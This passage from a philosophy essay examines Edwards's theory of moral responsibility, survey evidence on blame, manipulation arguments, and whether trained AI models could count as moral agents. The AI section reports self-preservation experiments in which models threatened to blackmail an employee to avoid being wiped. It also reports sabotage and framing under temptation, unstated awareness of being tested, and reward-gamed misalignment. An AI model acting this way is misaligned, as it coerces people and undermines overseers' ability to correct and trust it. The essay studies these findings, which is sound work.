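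Addiction raises a similar problem. According to *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility*, lay people associate addiction with a loss of free will. Edwards, however, thought the drunkard's inability was no excuse. The paper also cites a study of how people judge immoral behaviour, in which abstract belief in free will made no further difference once the researchers controlled for how capable of choosing people thought the wrongdoer was. On this evidence, Edwards was right that people can blame without relying on a metaphysical theory. But they do look for a capacity to choose, and they may think that a craving takes it away.

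### Blame in other countries

Most of these participants were American students, so their answers cannot show what people in general think. Inarimori and colleagues report a study that put the abstract question about Universe A to people in four places. Most people in each place denied that anyone in that universe could be fully responsible (75% in the United States, 72% in India, 68% in Colombia and 63% in Hong Kong), so this response is not limited to American students.

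The survey by Hannikainen and colleagues covered 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. About half read about Bill, who murders his family in a determined universe. The rest read about Martin, who kills his friend Adam for having an affair with his wife. Scientists have put a chip in Martin's brain to make him kill Adam if he decides not to, but they never need to use it, as in Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones. Participants tended to hold both men responsible, so blame for determined wrongdoing is not confined to the West.

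The comparison between the two men is less favourable to Edwards. American, European and Middle Eastern participants were more willing to blame and punish Martin, who was the ultimate source of his act, than Bill, who was not. This difference mattered much less to Asian participants. The stories differ in other ways too, but Bill's crime is if anything worse, so its severity is unlikely to explain why Western participants judged him less harshly. Edwards's claim that people ignore where the will came from fits the Asian answers better than the Western ones.

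### Whether agreement would show that the blame is deserved

If better experiments showed that nearly everyone blames willing wrongdoers regardless of what caused their wills, they would vindicate Edwards's claim about common sense. From that claim he concludes only that the Arminians can no longer appeal to common sense and must rely on philosophical arguments instead. Nahmias and colleagues similarly think that popular support gives a theory "squatters' rights" and leaves its opponents with the burden of proof.

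A bolder answer is that ordinary people's agreement with Edwards would settle the matter. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that we should try to understand responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and the part they play in our lives, before we turn to metaphysics. If responsibility consists in these attitudes, someone who says that malice never deserves resentment because it has causes is using a different idea of desert from everyone else's, and it is hard to see why the rest of us should adopt it.

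However, people can agree and all be wrong. Nichols and Knobe compare blame with probability. People often make incorrect inferences about probability, and many psychologists think this is because the rules they use are themselves faulty. Our rules for blaming might be faulty too. Irrelevant details also affect how harshly people punish. Small and Loewenstein had players of a game penalise an anonymous cheat, whom they picked by drawing a number. Those who set the penalty just after drawing were harsher than those who set it just before, although they learned nothing about the person from the number. Cullen found in *When do circumstances excuse* that people's moral attitudes are often a better predictor of which explanation of an act they prefer than their beliefs about its causes are. People may therefore overlook the causes of a wrong because they already condemn it.

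Agreement would be better evidence if it survived reflection, and the results on that are mixed. In the international survey, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see free will as incompatible with determinism. When Nichols and Knobe pointed out to 19 students that the abstract and concrete answers contradict each other, 10 gave up the claim that Bill was responsible and 9 kept it. One of Nahmias's team gave the story of Fred and Barney to students who had just spent two weeks on free will. 83% of them said that the twins acted freely, compared with 76% of untrained students, but the trained students' teacher was a compatibilist.

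A Calvinist has a further reason for caution, because he believes the people in these surveys are fallen. Edwards trusts ordinary people's sense of desert because he identifies it with conscience. He then has to explain why conscience is reliable when people condemn Bill but not when most of them judge that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible. His explanation is that words like "must" mislead them, but the research on bypassing has not yet shown that he is right.

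The surveys are also about robbery, fraud, rape and murder, whereas Edwards wanted to justify blame for not loving God, and endless punishment for it. He says the size of the punishment affects only our imagination, since moral necessity rules out either all just punishment or none. That is true of necessity, but punishment must also be in proportion to the offence. Someone can blame Fred for keeping the wallet without thinking he deserves to suffer for ever.

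## Whether it matters where a person's motives came from

Edwards thought ordinary people ignore what caused a wrongdoer's will, and he argued that they are right to. In *The Essence Of The Virtue and Vice Of Dispositions Of the Heart*, which opens Part IV of *Freedom of the Will*, he maintains that the vice of a disposition or choice lies in its nature, not its cause. On his view, ingratitude is hateful because of what it is, however the person became ungrateful. If Edwards is right, sinners cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that they inherited their sinful hearts.

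### The regress of faults

As Edwards understood his opponents, they held that a bad inclination or choice is our fault only if it came from something else that was already our fault. Suppose a clerk spreads a lie about a colleague he envies. Edwards's argument then runs as follows:

1. On the opponents' principle, the clerk's choice is not his fault merely because it is spiteful. It is his fault only if an earlier fault of his produced it, such as a decision to nurse his envy.
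2. The decision to nurse his envy is likewise his fault only if a still earlier fault produced it.
3. The clerk has not existed for ever, so the series must begin with something that no earlier fault of his produced.
4. If that beginning is not his fault, nothing that followed from it is his fault either.
5. If it is his fault, that must be because of its own nature, and the principle is false.

The principle is that something is a person's fault only if it was produced by something earlier that was also that person's fault. If so, nobody whose life had a beginning can ever be at fault. Edwards assumes that people are sometimes at fault, so he rejects the principle. An opponent who traces the blame back to a first cause and stops there has blamed that cause for its own nature, which is what the opponent was trying to avoid.

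The argument applies to praise too. Edwards says that a man who decides to make himself love virtue, and succeeds, deserves praise for the decision only if some love of virtue or another good inclination already motivated it. Nobody would admire him if he did it to win an election. The English minister John Taylor had argued that God could not have created Adam righteous, because Adam first had to choose to be righteous. Edwards replies that on this view Adam's first choice of righteousness was not itself righteous, since no such choice came before it. Whatever followed from that choice was its necessary effect, so it could not be holy either, because Taylor had said that necessary holiness is not holiness.

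Edwards thinks the mistake comes from the way we judge outward actions. When a hand signs a forged cheque, the movement is neither good nor bad in itself, and we rightly judge it by the forger's will that caused it. But people call choices "actions" as well, so they assume that a choice must also get its moral character from whatever caused it. Edwards allows that whoever causes another's wickedness may be wicked too, but he counts the two as separate wrongs.

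An objector may still say that a person is to blame only for what they are the author of. Edwards answers that "author" has two senses. An arsonist is the author of a fire because he chose to start it. Nobody can be the author of their own first choice in this way, since that would require an earlier choice. But a person is also the author of a choice by making it, and Edwards thinks blame for choices requires no more than that. Reid could accept this second sense and add that someone who makes a choice must have the power not to make it.

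Edwards notes in *It Is Agreeable To Common sense, And The Natural Notions of Mankind* that angry people mention a man's inborn "vile natural temper" to make his wrong sound worse. This ordinary way of speaking gives Edwards some support, but the same people might think differently once they had calmed down and heard how the man's father treated him.

### Whether the thesis is trivial

Two of Edwards's critics, West and Bledsoe, thought he had proved only what everyone believes. West calls Edwards's argument a "laboured section". He says that virtue and vice are attributes of people who act, and that nobody will dispute that their essence lies in their nature. If they were separate creatures living in us, he argues, we could punish them without affecting ourselves. Bledsoe, in *Of the proposition that "The essence of the virtue and vice"*, agrees that bad acts of will are bad, "whatever may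 have been their origin or cause", but calls this a truism.

But Taylor and Kant had both disputed the thesis. Kant held that human beings must have made themselves good or evil, because otherwise they could be neither. So the thesis is not trivial, though West and Bledsoe may be right that it does not count against their own views.

Bledsoe has a better objection. He grants that virtue is virtue whatever its source, but argues that no outside power can produce it in us, and that whatever such a power did produce would not be *our* virtue. Similarly, a horse is a horse wherever it comes from, but anyone who tells us that horses drop out of the clouds is either talking about phantoms or badly mistaken. Bledsoe thinks the same reasoning applies to vice.

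Bledsoe's example supports Edwards's view more than his own. If an animal with all the organs and habits of a horse fell out of a cloud, we would have to admit that it was a horse. Bledsoe needs an example of something that is what it is partly because of where it came from, such as a banknote. A forged note is not money, even if nobody can tell it from a real one.

Edwards's regress argument refutes the view that every fault needs an earlier fault, but it does not settle whether malice's blameworthiness depends on its origin. Someone can give up that view and still think that certain origins cancel blame, for instance that a man is not to blame for malice that someone else implanted in him. This condition starts no regress, because it does not require him to have done anything wrong beforehand.

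Bledsoe also accuses Edwards of appealing to the origin of an act when it suits him while forbidding his opponents to do the same. In his book on original sin, Edwards argued that no act of Adam's could have been virtuous unless it came from a virtuous disposition, which God must have given him. Edwards can answer that the disposition is at work in the act, as love is at work in a kind deed, and so belongs to the act's nature. That God gave Adam the disposition explains how he came to have it but does not explain why it was good.

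### Galen Strawson's version of the regress

Edwards rejects his opponents' principle because it would leave nobody at fault. A sceptic can keep the principle and accept the result. Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, does much the same in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). He calls this the Basic Argument:

1. You do what you do because of the way you are, mentally speaking.
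2. So you are truly responsible for your actions only if you are also truly responsible for some of the mental features that lead you to perform them.
3. You are truly responsible for those features only if you intentionally gave them to yourself.
4. You could have done so only in the light of preferences and values you already had, and you would have to be truly responsible for those as well.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

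Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but says that how they try to change, and how far they succeed, depends on what they were already like. Undetermined choices would not make them ultimately responsible for the change, because a person whose character improved partly by chance would merely be lucky. He concludes that it is ultimately no more just to punish people for their actions than for the colour of their hair.

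Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that eternal torment in hell could be just. In a later paper, *The Bounds of Freedom*, he grants that there is also a compatibilist kind, which requires only that someone be a normal adult acting without compulsion. Many compatibilists see no need for any "ultimate" responsibility beyond this. Edwards needs the stronger kind because he believes that there is a hell and that sinners deserve it, so he has to deny the second step.

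Strawson thinks ordinary thought supports that step. He reports that the argument convinces almost all his students, and that only two had rejected it in fifteen years. Both were religious, and argued that we know too little to rule out true responsibility. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Robert Hartman replies that ordinary thought also supports the opposite view. He imagines two citizens who would both freely help a beggar if they had been lucky enough to have a good upbringing. Only the one who had that luck stops to help. We praise him more than the other, although he did not choose his upbringing. We may also feel that luck should make no difference to what people deserve, but then our intuitions conflict, and Strawson needs a further reason to prefer the one that supports his argument.

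This is a fair reply to Strawson. But it does not fully support Edwards, because the helper's upbringing only contributes to what he does. Hartman himself distinguishes such luck from causes that are sufficient to produce an act, and Edwards thinks motives are sufficient causes.

The regress shows that we cannot both blame people and require them to have made themselves. Edwards gives up the requirement because he is less sure of it than he is that malice deserves blame, while Strawson keeps it and gives up at least ultimate blame. To make progress, we need cases where a person has plainly bad motives that someone else plainly gave them.

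### Professor Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher who denies that people deserve blame in the basic sense, devised four such cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Earlier causes determine his decision, but he deliberates, has no irresistible urge, and would have decided differently if some of his reasons had been different. He also approves of the desire he acts on.

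- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He often reasons egoistically anyway, but without the button he would not have killed her.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason egoistically much of the time, which leads him to kill White. They cannot control him directly.
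- **Case 3:** Rigorous training by his family and community made Plum just as egoistic, when he was too young to prevent it.
- **Case 4:** Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and is just as egoistic.

Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in Case 1. He argues that no difference between any case and the next could matter to Plum's responsibility, so we must excuse him in Case 4 as well. On his view, Plum is excused in every case because causes beyond his control determine what he does. To answer the objection that only the scientists' meddling excuses Plum, Pereboom replaces the scientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. He thinks we would still excuse Plum.

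Alfred Mele's zygote argument, which Fischer quotes in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), needs only one case. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, having worked out from the laws of nature and the state of the universe that it will grow into Ernie, who will bring the event about. Thirty years later Ernie is sane, self-controlled and well informed. He thinks the matter over, judges it best to do what Diana planned, and does it. The argument is:

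1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not responsible for anything he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, no difference between his zygote and anyone else's matters to responsibility.
3. So determinism rules out responsibility.

Mele himself is undecided about the first premise and does not accept the conclusion.

Matthew Hart, who defends the Reformed position in his thesis *Theological Determinism and the Goodness of God* (2019), says that Calvinists have more trouble with these arguments than other determinists do. A secular compatibilist might say that ordinary people differ from Ernie because nobody planned their lives. Hart cannot say this because he believes God determines everything people do.

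### Blaming the designed wrongdoer

Edwards's thesis commits him to blaming Plum in all four cases, because Plum is equally selfish whoever made him so. Frankfurt similarly holds that if a person wholeheartedly wants to do something and the desire fits the rest of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way" when we judge him.

Fischer tries to make this easier to accept by starting from an ordinary birth. John and Mary use contraception, but it fails and they have Ernie. Their intentions on the night he was conceived can hardly affect whether he is responsible for something he does at thirty. Fischer then supposes that they did want a child, and even intended him to do this very thing, and he sees no reason to judge Ernie differently. If he is right, it should not matter when Diana has the same intention. Fischer admits that someone who begins with Diana can argue in the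 other direction, and calls the result a stalemate.

Hart thinks this concedes too little to Pereboom. Most people are unsure whether an ordinary man in a deterministic world is to blame, but they feel confident that Plum is not to blame when the scientists alter his brain. It is therefore harder to believe that Plum is responsible in all four cases than that he is responsible in none. Hart is right that the order of the cases does not make the two positions equally plausible. But in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom does not claim that compatibilists who judge the cases differently are irrational.

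Guillaume Bignon proposed that people are responsible only for choices that flow from their God-given character and desires. This would excuse Plum when neuroscientists interfere with him but still leave ordinary sinners to blame. Hart, who shares Bignon's theology, rejects the proposal because it does not explain why the same desires should excuse a man if scientists gave them to him but not if God did. Besides, if God determines everything, the scientists may be the means by which God gives Plum his character.

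Hart prefers to say that we have no clear intuition about whether Plum is to blame when someone else has designed his motives, and that we should therefore be equally uncertain about ordinary people in a determined world. But a Calvinist has further evidence, because the Bible treats people as responsible and, Hart thinks, also supports the view that God determines what they do. His reply is reasonable for anyone who accepts both claims, but an Arminian who accepts only the first will conclude from the same cases that God does not determine people's choices.

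Hart also tells a story meant to produce the opposite intuition. Scientists discover that a goddess, now dead, inserted genetic instructions into about a tenth of humanity. The instructions determine everything these people do, working through their characters and desires without compelling them. Jack visits his old friend Algernon, who has just learned that he is one of these people. Algernon hits him twice in the face and gleefully explains that nobody can blame him. Hart expects us to side with Jack when he fights back, and to feel that Algernon deserves it.

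Most readers will probably side with Jack, but he would be entitled to defend himself even against a man who was not responsible. The story also makes Algernon infuriating, and anger may affect how readers judge him. The story's best feature is that Algernon's life has been no different from Jack's on the inside. If Jack had found his own name on the scientists' list, it is hard to imagine him deciding that he had never done anything wrong.

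### Whether Edwards could accept a condition about history

Fischer holds Plum responsible in Pereboom's Case 2, where the scientists act only at the beginning of Plum's life, but not in Case 1. He and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an act only if the process that leads to it is reasons-responsive and is their own. People make the process their own by taking responsibility for it, which requires them to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. These beliefs must be based on their evidence in an appropriate way. A child might form them by noticing that people are hurt when she is unkind and scold her for it.

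Pereboom answers that Plum owns his reasoning in Case 1 too. People sometimes behave badly after disappointing news, and we don't say their reasoning is no longer their own. The button is another brief influence from outside. Pereboom specifies that the scientists add 15 units of egoism, just enough to guarantee the murder. They would have needed 16 if Plum had recently had a good pay rise. The influence is therefore not irresistible, but Pereboom thinks it excuses Plum.

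Michael Preciado's *A Reformed View of Freedom* (2019) argues that Fischer and Ravizza's theory fits Reformed theology. According to Marco Barone's book review, Preciado thinks the Reformed idea of rational spontaneity is a primitive form of reasons-responsiveness. He also finds that the Reformed, including Edwards, do not require people to be the ultimate source of their actions, and that they share a "subjectivist condition" about how responsible people see themselves. Preciado therefore sides with Helm against Muller on whether Edwards broke with the older theologians.

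Edwards requires a moral agent to have a sense of desert, which resembles Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of blame. Both concern what people believe now, but Fischer and Ravizza also require people to have come to that belief in the right way. This second requirement is about people's past, and nothing in Edwards's definition of a moral agent corresponds to it.

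In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Mele distinguishes two kinds of condition that responsibility might place on a person's past. A positive condition requires the person to have a history of a certain kind, and so implies that nobody could be responsible for the first thing they ever did. A negative condition requires only that certain things did not happen to the person. Fischer defends a positive condition in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021).

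Mele prefers a negative requirement about a person's history, one that only rules out certain pasts, because of imaginary people like Athena, who is magically created as an adult with beliefs and values she can give up. He is not sure that such a person is possible, but if she is, he thinks she might be responsible for what she does in her first moment.

Edwards believed that Adam was rather like Athena, since Adam was holy from the moment God created him and did not need to choose holiness first. A positive condition would deny Adam any credit for his first holy act, so Edwards must reject it. He would have to reject it for blame too. If an adult came into existence full of malice and at once struck the nearest person, the malice would be hateful by its nature, and Edwards would have to blame the attacker even though the attacker had no past.

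A negative condition is harder for him to dismiss. Mele describes an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Mele excuses people like her if four things are true:

- For years their values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- They were responsible for having those values.
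- Recent manipulation, to which they did not agree, suddenly and radically changed their values.
- The change left them unable to bring themselves to refuse, or able to do so only through values that the manipulators had also given them.

Edwards could reply that the woman is now as malicious as any killer, and that her victims would resent her just as much. But suppose the manipulators restore her old values that evening, and she is horrified by what she did. Edwards cannot say that her guilt disappeared with her malice, because Calvinists teach that converted people still deserve punishment for their earlier sins and escape it only through Christ. He would have to say that the woman, now kind again, deserves to be punished for murder, which is very hard to believe.

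If Edwards accepted Mele's condition, he would have difficulty accounting for conversion. Paul persecuted Christians until, on the Reformed account, God suddenly changed his heart without asking him. Mele's condition would seem to deny Paul any credit for his first act of faith. Calvin might accept that result, since he thought that God rewards his own gifts, but Edwards holds that a love of virtue deserves praise whatever produced it. Edwards could apply the condition only to blame, but his regress argument gives him no reason to treat blame and praise differently.

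If the condition applied only to blame, it would excuse very few people. On the Reformed view, fallen people have been corrupt from birth, so nobody erased a good character they had built for themselves. Edwards could therefore admit that the woman has an excuse and still blame ordinary sinners, but he would need to explain the difference. If she is excused because she never chose her new values, then a man born malicious is excused too, since he never chose his. He has no such excuse if hers is that the manipulators destroyed a character she had made her own.

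## Whether a trained model has motives of the kind Edwards requires

If Edwards is right that malice deserves blame whatever produced it, the fact that a company trained an AI model to have bad preferences would not excuse the model. But the model must first have motives, and it must also meet Edwards's definition of a moral agent, which requires inclinations from which its acts follow, an understanding that can grasp motives, a sense of good, evil and desert, and a capacity to be moved by moral reasons.

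Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing. After each error, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. This teaches the model to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Developers then train it on examples of good replies and reinforce the replies that score well, so that it usually behaves as one character, a helpful assistant. The weights then stay fixed, and the same tendencies appear across conversations, including some that developers did not choose. The AI company Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the default and admits that it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. A trained preference is a stable tendency, produced by this training, to favour some outcomes or actions over others.

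### Whether a computation can have moral necessity

A critic might argue that a model's outputs seem to have only natural necessity, like the fall of a stone, because everything the model does follows from arithmetic on its weights.

Edwards holds that natural and moral necessity differ mainly in what they connect. In *Of the distinction of natural and moral Necessity, and Inability*, he also declines to say that "the nature of things" has no part in moral necessity. A slanderer's envy presumably works through her brain cells, but we don't conclude that her slander was like a stone falling. Likewise, which kind of necessity a model is under depends on whether some of its arithmetic amounts to an inclination and a choice, and the presence of arithmetic alone doesn't settle that.

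Much of what a model does would still fail this test. A model that answers "4" when asked for two plus two is under natural necessity, as Edwards said we are when we assent to the sum. A better candidate for moral necessity is a model that can convert ten temperatures or twenty, and converts ten because it prefers to avoid tedious work.

### Inclinations from which acts follow

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They offered each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which it preferred. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how strongly the model favours each outcome, that would account for its answers. In their statistical model, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

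P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two outcomes into a probability.

The utilities fitted larger models' preferences better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triads formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the model's internal activity.

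This partly answers Reid's complaint that we can measure a motive's strength only by seeing which motive wins. The researchers estimated utilities from one set of choices and used them to predict others. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is good evidence that the utilities measure something real, but it falls well short of the unfailing connection that Edwards needs.

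Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are so orderly. They reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of comparisons on average. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

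When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Larger models were not always more consistent. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering raised the score of the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3% to 58.2%.

The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, even if the model's choices otherwise follow the order closely, as they usually did. But it is lenient toward a model that ignores the improvements altogether, which passes because its choices never move in the wrong direction. Opus 4.6's choices changed notably little from one version to the next, so its high score may partly reflect indifference.

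Edwards could accept much inconsistency, since his drunkard resolves in the morning not to drink and drinks in the evening, each time following the strongest motive of the moment. A model that answers inconsistently may therefore still have inclinations, though its inconsistency suggests that many of them are what Edwards called occasional rather than habitual, and depend on the wording of the options.

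Both studies mostly asked models what they preferred, but Edwards is interested in what people do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a short version of a task or a long one with twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even when they would have to produce the same amount of text. This rules out the simple explanation that they were saving words. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the more capable ones showed the effect more strongly (a correlation of 0.83).

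Wang and colleagues also let models write about whatever they liked, then devised questions to elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these to questions real people had asked. A typical model's preferences were strong enough to predict that it would choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite 97% of the time.

Developers had no obvious reason to want either preference, since people buy these models partly to do tedious work. The researchers could not compare the models with versions trained only to predict text, so they do not know which stage of training produced the preferences. This would not matter to Edwards, because an inclination does not have to be intended to count as one.

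Other results count against calling these preferences motives. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by offering them outcomes that matched their stated preferences, and found no reliable effect. We would doubt that a man loved money if no amount of it made him work harder. Some models also favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. In six of the 20 models, this bias decided at least three-quarters of choices between otherwise equal questions. An option's position gives no reason to choose it, so these models resemble Edwards's man picking a square on the chessboard.

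A further difficulty is that a model usually picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same model can choose differently in the same situation. If it favours one task with a probability of 60%, its choice depends on the draw, which is not part of its preferences. Moral necessity in Edwards's sense requires a sure connection between motive and choice. A model comes close to that when its preference is so strong that almost any draw gives the same result, or when its operators turn the randomness off.

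### An understanding that takes in motives

For Edwards, something can be a motive only if the person has it in view. A model's choices depend on the text it is given, but that isn't enough for it to have a motive in view, since a search engine's results also depend on the text it is given. The model should also grasp what an option would lead to.

Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 imaginary situations that could each end well or badly. One starting point might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and another only 20%. Larger models tended to value starting points according to where they were likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models were evidently using what they had learned about how the world works. The models also valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at about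 the average of the values they gave its possible winners, weighted by each candidate's chances.

A model can also take something into account without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used this method to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had registered that it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a truthful description, so they checked their findings with other methods.

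These results favour the view that models meet Edwards's condition, because he requires a motive to be in view but does not require anyone to state it. They also mean a model's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

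### A sense of good, evil and desert

Researchers often test models' moral understanding by comparing the models' judgments about short stories with people's. High scores show that a model knows what people call wrong, but an anthropologist can know the same about a society whose morals she rejects. Edwards requires a sense of good and evil, which an agent might lack even if it has this knowledge.

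A test of how models behave under temptation gives better evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a fictional company in which an AI system reads the staff's emails and learns that Kyle, an employee who is having an affair, is about to wipe the system. Some models threaten to expose him. One wrote that using the affair was "an ethical gray area" that could count as blackmail, but decided that the stakes were high enough to justify it.

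Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the emails for the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in the fiction it had learned from. If so, it only looks like someone who knows better and does wrong anyway, as Turretin thought Adam did. An actor playing a blackmailer may also remark that blackmail is wrong, and we learn nothing about the actor's conscience from that.

The researchers found a related gap after training models on documents about Claude's character. A model answered differently when asked what Claude thought than when asked what it thought itself, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore know which values belong to the character it plays without fully holding them. Edwards would need the values to be the agent's own inclinations, not only its beliefs about someone else's.

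The evidence about desert is weaker still. After further training, one model declined to blackmail Kyle and wrote that an AI that would do such a thing "is exactly the kind of AI that *should* be shut down". That might be a judgment about what such an AI deserves, but it might equally be a judgment about safety, like the decision to put down a dangerous dog that nobody thinks is guilty. To tell these apart, one could describe two equally dangerous AIs, one malicious and the other faulty, and ask a model whether only the malicious one deserves punishment. Even a clear answer might only reflect what people think.

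### A capacity to be moved by moral reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether including moral reasons in training examples affects a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

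Another set of examples contained no temptations for the AI, which instead gave thoughtful advice to a user facing a moral dilemma. The examples followed Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how the model should act and why. Training on this set reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, matching a set of direct examples 28 times its size. The result depended on the quality of the advice, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

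Copying cannot easily explain this result, because the model learned from giving advice and then behaved better when it had to act. The result is the best evidence that something like a moral reason can move a model. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind AIs might have worked, in which case the model may have adopted a character rather than learned an argument.

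These experiments varied the reasons in the training examples, whereas Edwards is concerned with the reasons an agent has in view when it chooses. The work of Wang and colleagues comes closer to his concern. Models tended to choose questions they rated as offering more chance to help and to avoid those they rated as risky. They showed an even stronger tendency to avoid questions when an honest answer would be unwelcome. So morally relevant features affect what models choose, though not always for the better. But a dog can learn to leave a roast alone, and Edwards denies that moral reasons move dogs. He would want evidence that the model avoids a harmful question *because* answering would be wrong.

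If a model acts on a moral reason, it should usually act on the same reason in new situations, but often it does not. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name, although an agent's name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on examples of temptation, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes misalignment to rewards for work that merely looks successful, and finds that character training has not overcome their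 effects in practice.

Edwards does not require moral agents to be consistent, or even good. A hypocrite who is honest in church and cheats in the market still has all the faculties of a moral agent. But we have other evidence that he understands honesty, such as his anger when someone cheats him. With a model, the same inconsistency may mean that it never grasped the reason to be honest and only learned how to behave in certain settings.

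### Moral agent, fire or something in between

A model most plausibly acts from moral necessity when it turns down an opportunity to blackmail someone. It describes the options and their consequences, calls one of them manipulative, and acts on a disposition that makes refusal nearly certain. Nothing else prevents it from sending the threat. Each part of Edwards's definition appears to have a counterpart in this case.

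Some philosophers would go further and say that the model has free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that a system has free will "in a pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense" if it acts on intentions, has alternative possibilities and has causal control over what it does. He builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat something as having beliefs and goals when this explains its behaviour well. Frank Martela takes a similar view in a 2025 paper whose abstract Neuroscience News reproduces. He discusses Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and argues that we can explain its behaviour only by supposing that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He adds that this does not make it conscious.

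These arguments support Edwards's first two conditions, on inclination and understanding, but not the moral ones. An agent that only plays Minecraft could meet the criteria of List and Martela without any idea of right and wrong.

Other philosophers deny that such behaviour is enough for free will. MacBride (2023) argues in *Choice Paralysis* that List has not adequately explained how an agent has free will, because what the agent's intentions are about can be indeterminate. For example, if one of Wang's models picks the shorter list of Roman numerals, it may dislike tedium, or may have learned that long, repetitive answers tend to contain mistakes. If its behaviour fits both descriptions, we may not be entitled to say which motive it has, or that it has one at all.

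*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List confuses functional autonomy with free will, which it says requires consciousness. It cites research in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. This finding should trouble Edwards more than List, because Edwards relies on ordinary people's judgments about blame.

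Edwards's definition of a moral agent does not mention consciousness, but his account of the will may presuppose it. He holds that people choose what appears most agreeable to them. If nothing appears to a model at all, then nothing can be agreeable to it, and its "preferences" are dispositions like the tendency of fire to spread. This is the best case for excluding models from moral agency altogether. They can reason and discuss desert, but we do not know whether they feel anything. Edwards excludes animals for nearly the opposite reason. A horse presumably feels hunger and pain, but in his view it cannot reason or think about what it deserves.

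One can hold that models meet only some of Edwards's conditions without settling whether they are conscious. Models' preferences predict what they do, and they take account of consequences, so in a functional sense they have inclinations and understanding. There is some evidence that moral reasons can move them, though it is hard to separate from evidence that they have learned a role. There is almost no evidence that they have a sense of desert. The view that they meet only some of the conditions fits the present evidence best, and it implies that current models are not moral agents in Edwards's sense, because he requires all of them.

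It would still make sense to say that a model fails to do something only because its preferences are against it. A horse that could clear a fence but will not jump also lacks only the inclination. We can say this of either without blaming it.

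## Telling unwillingness from incapacity in a model

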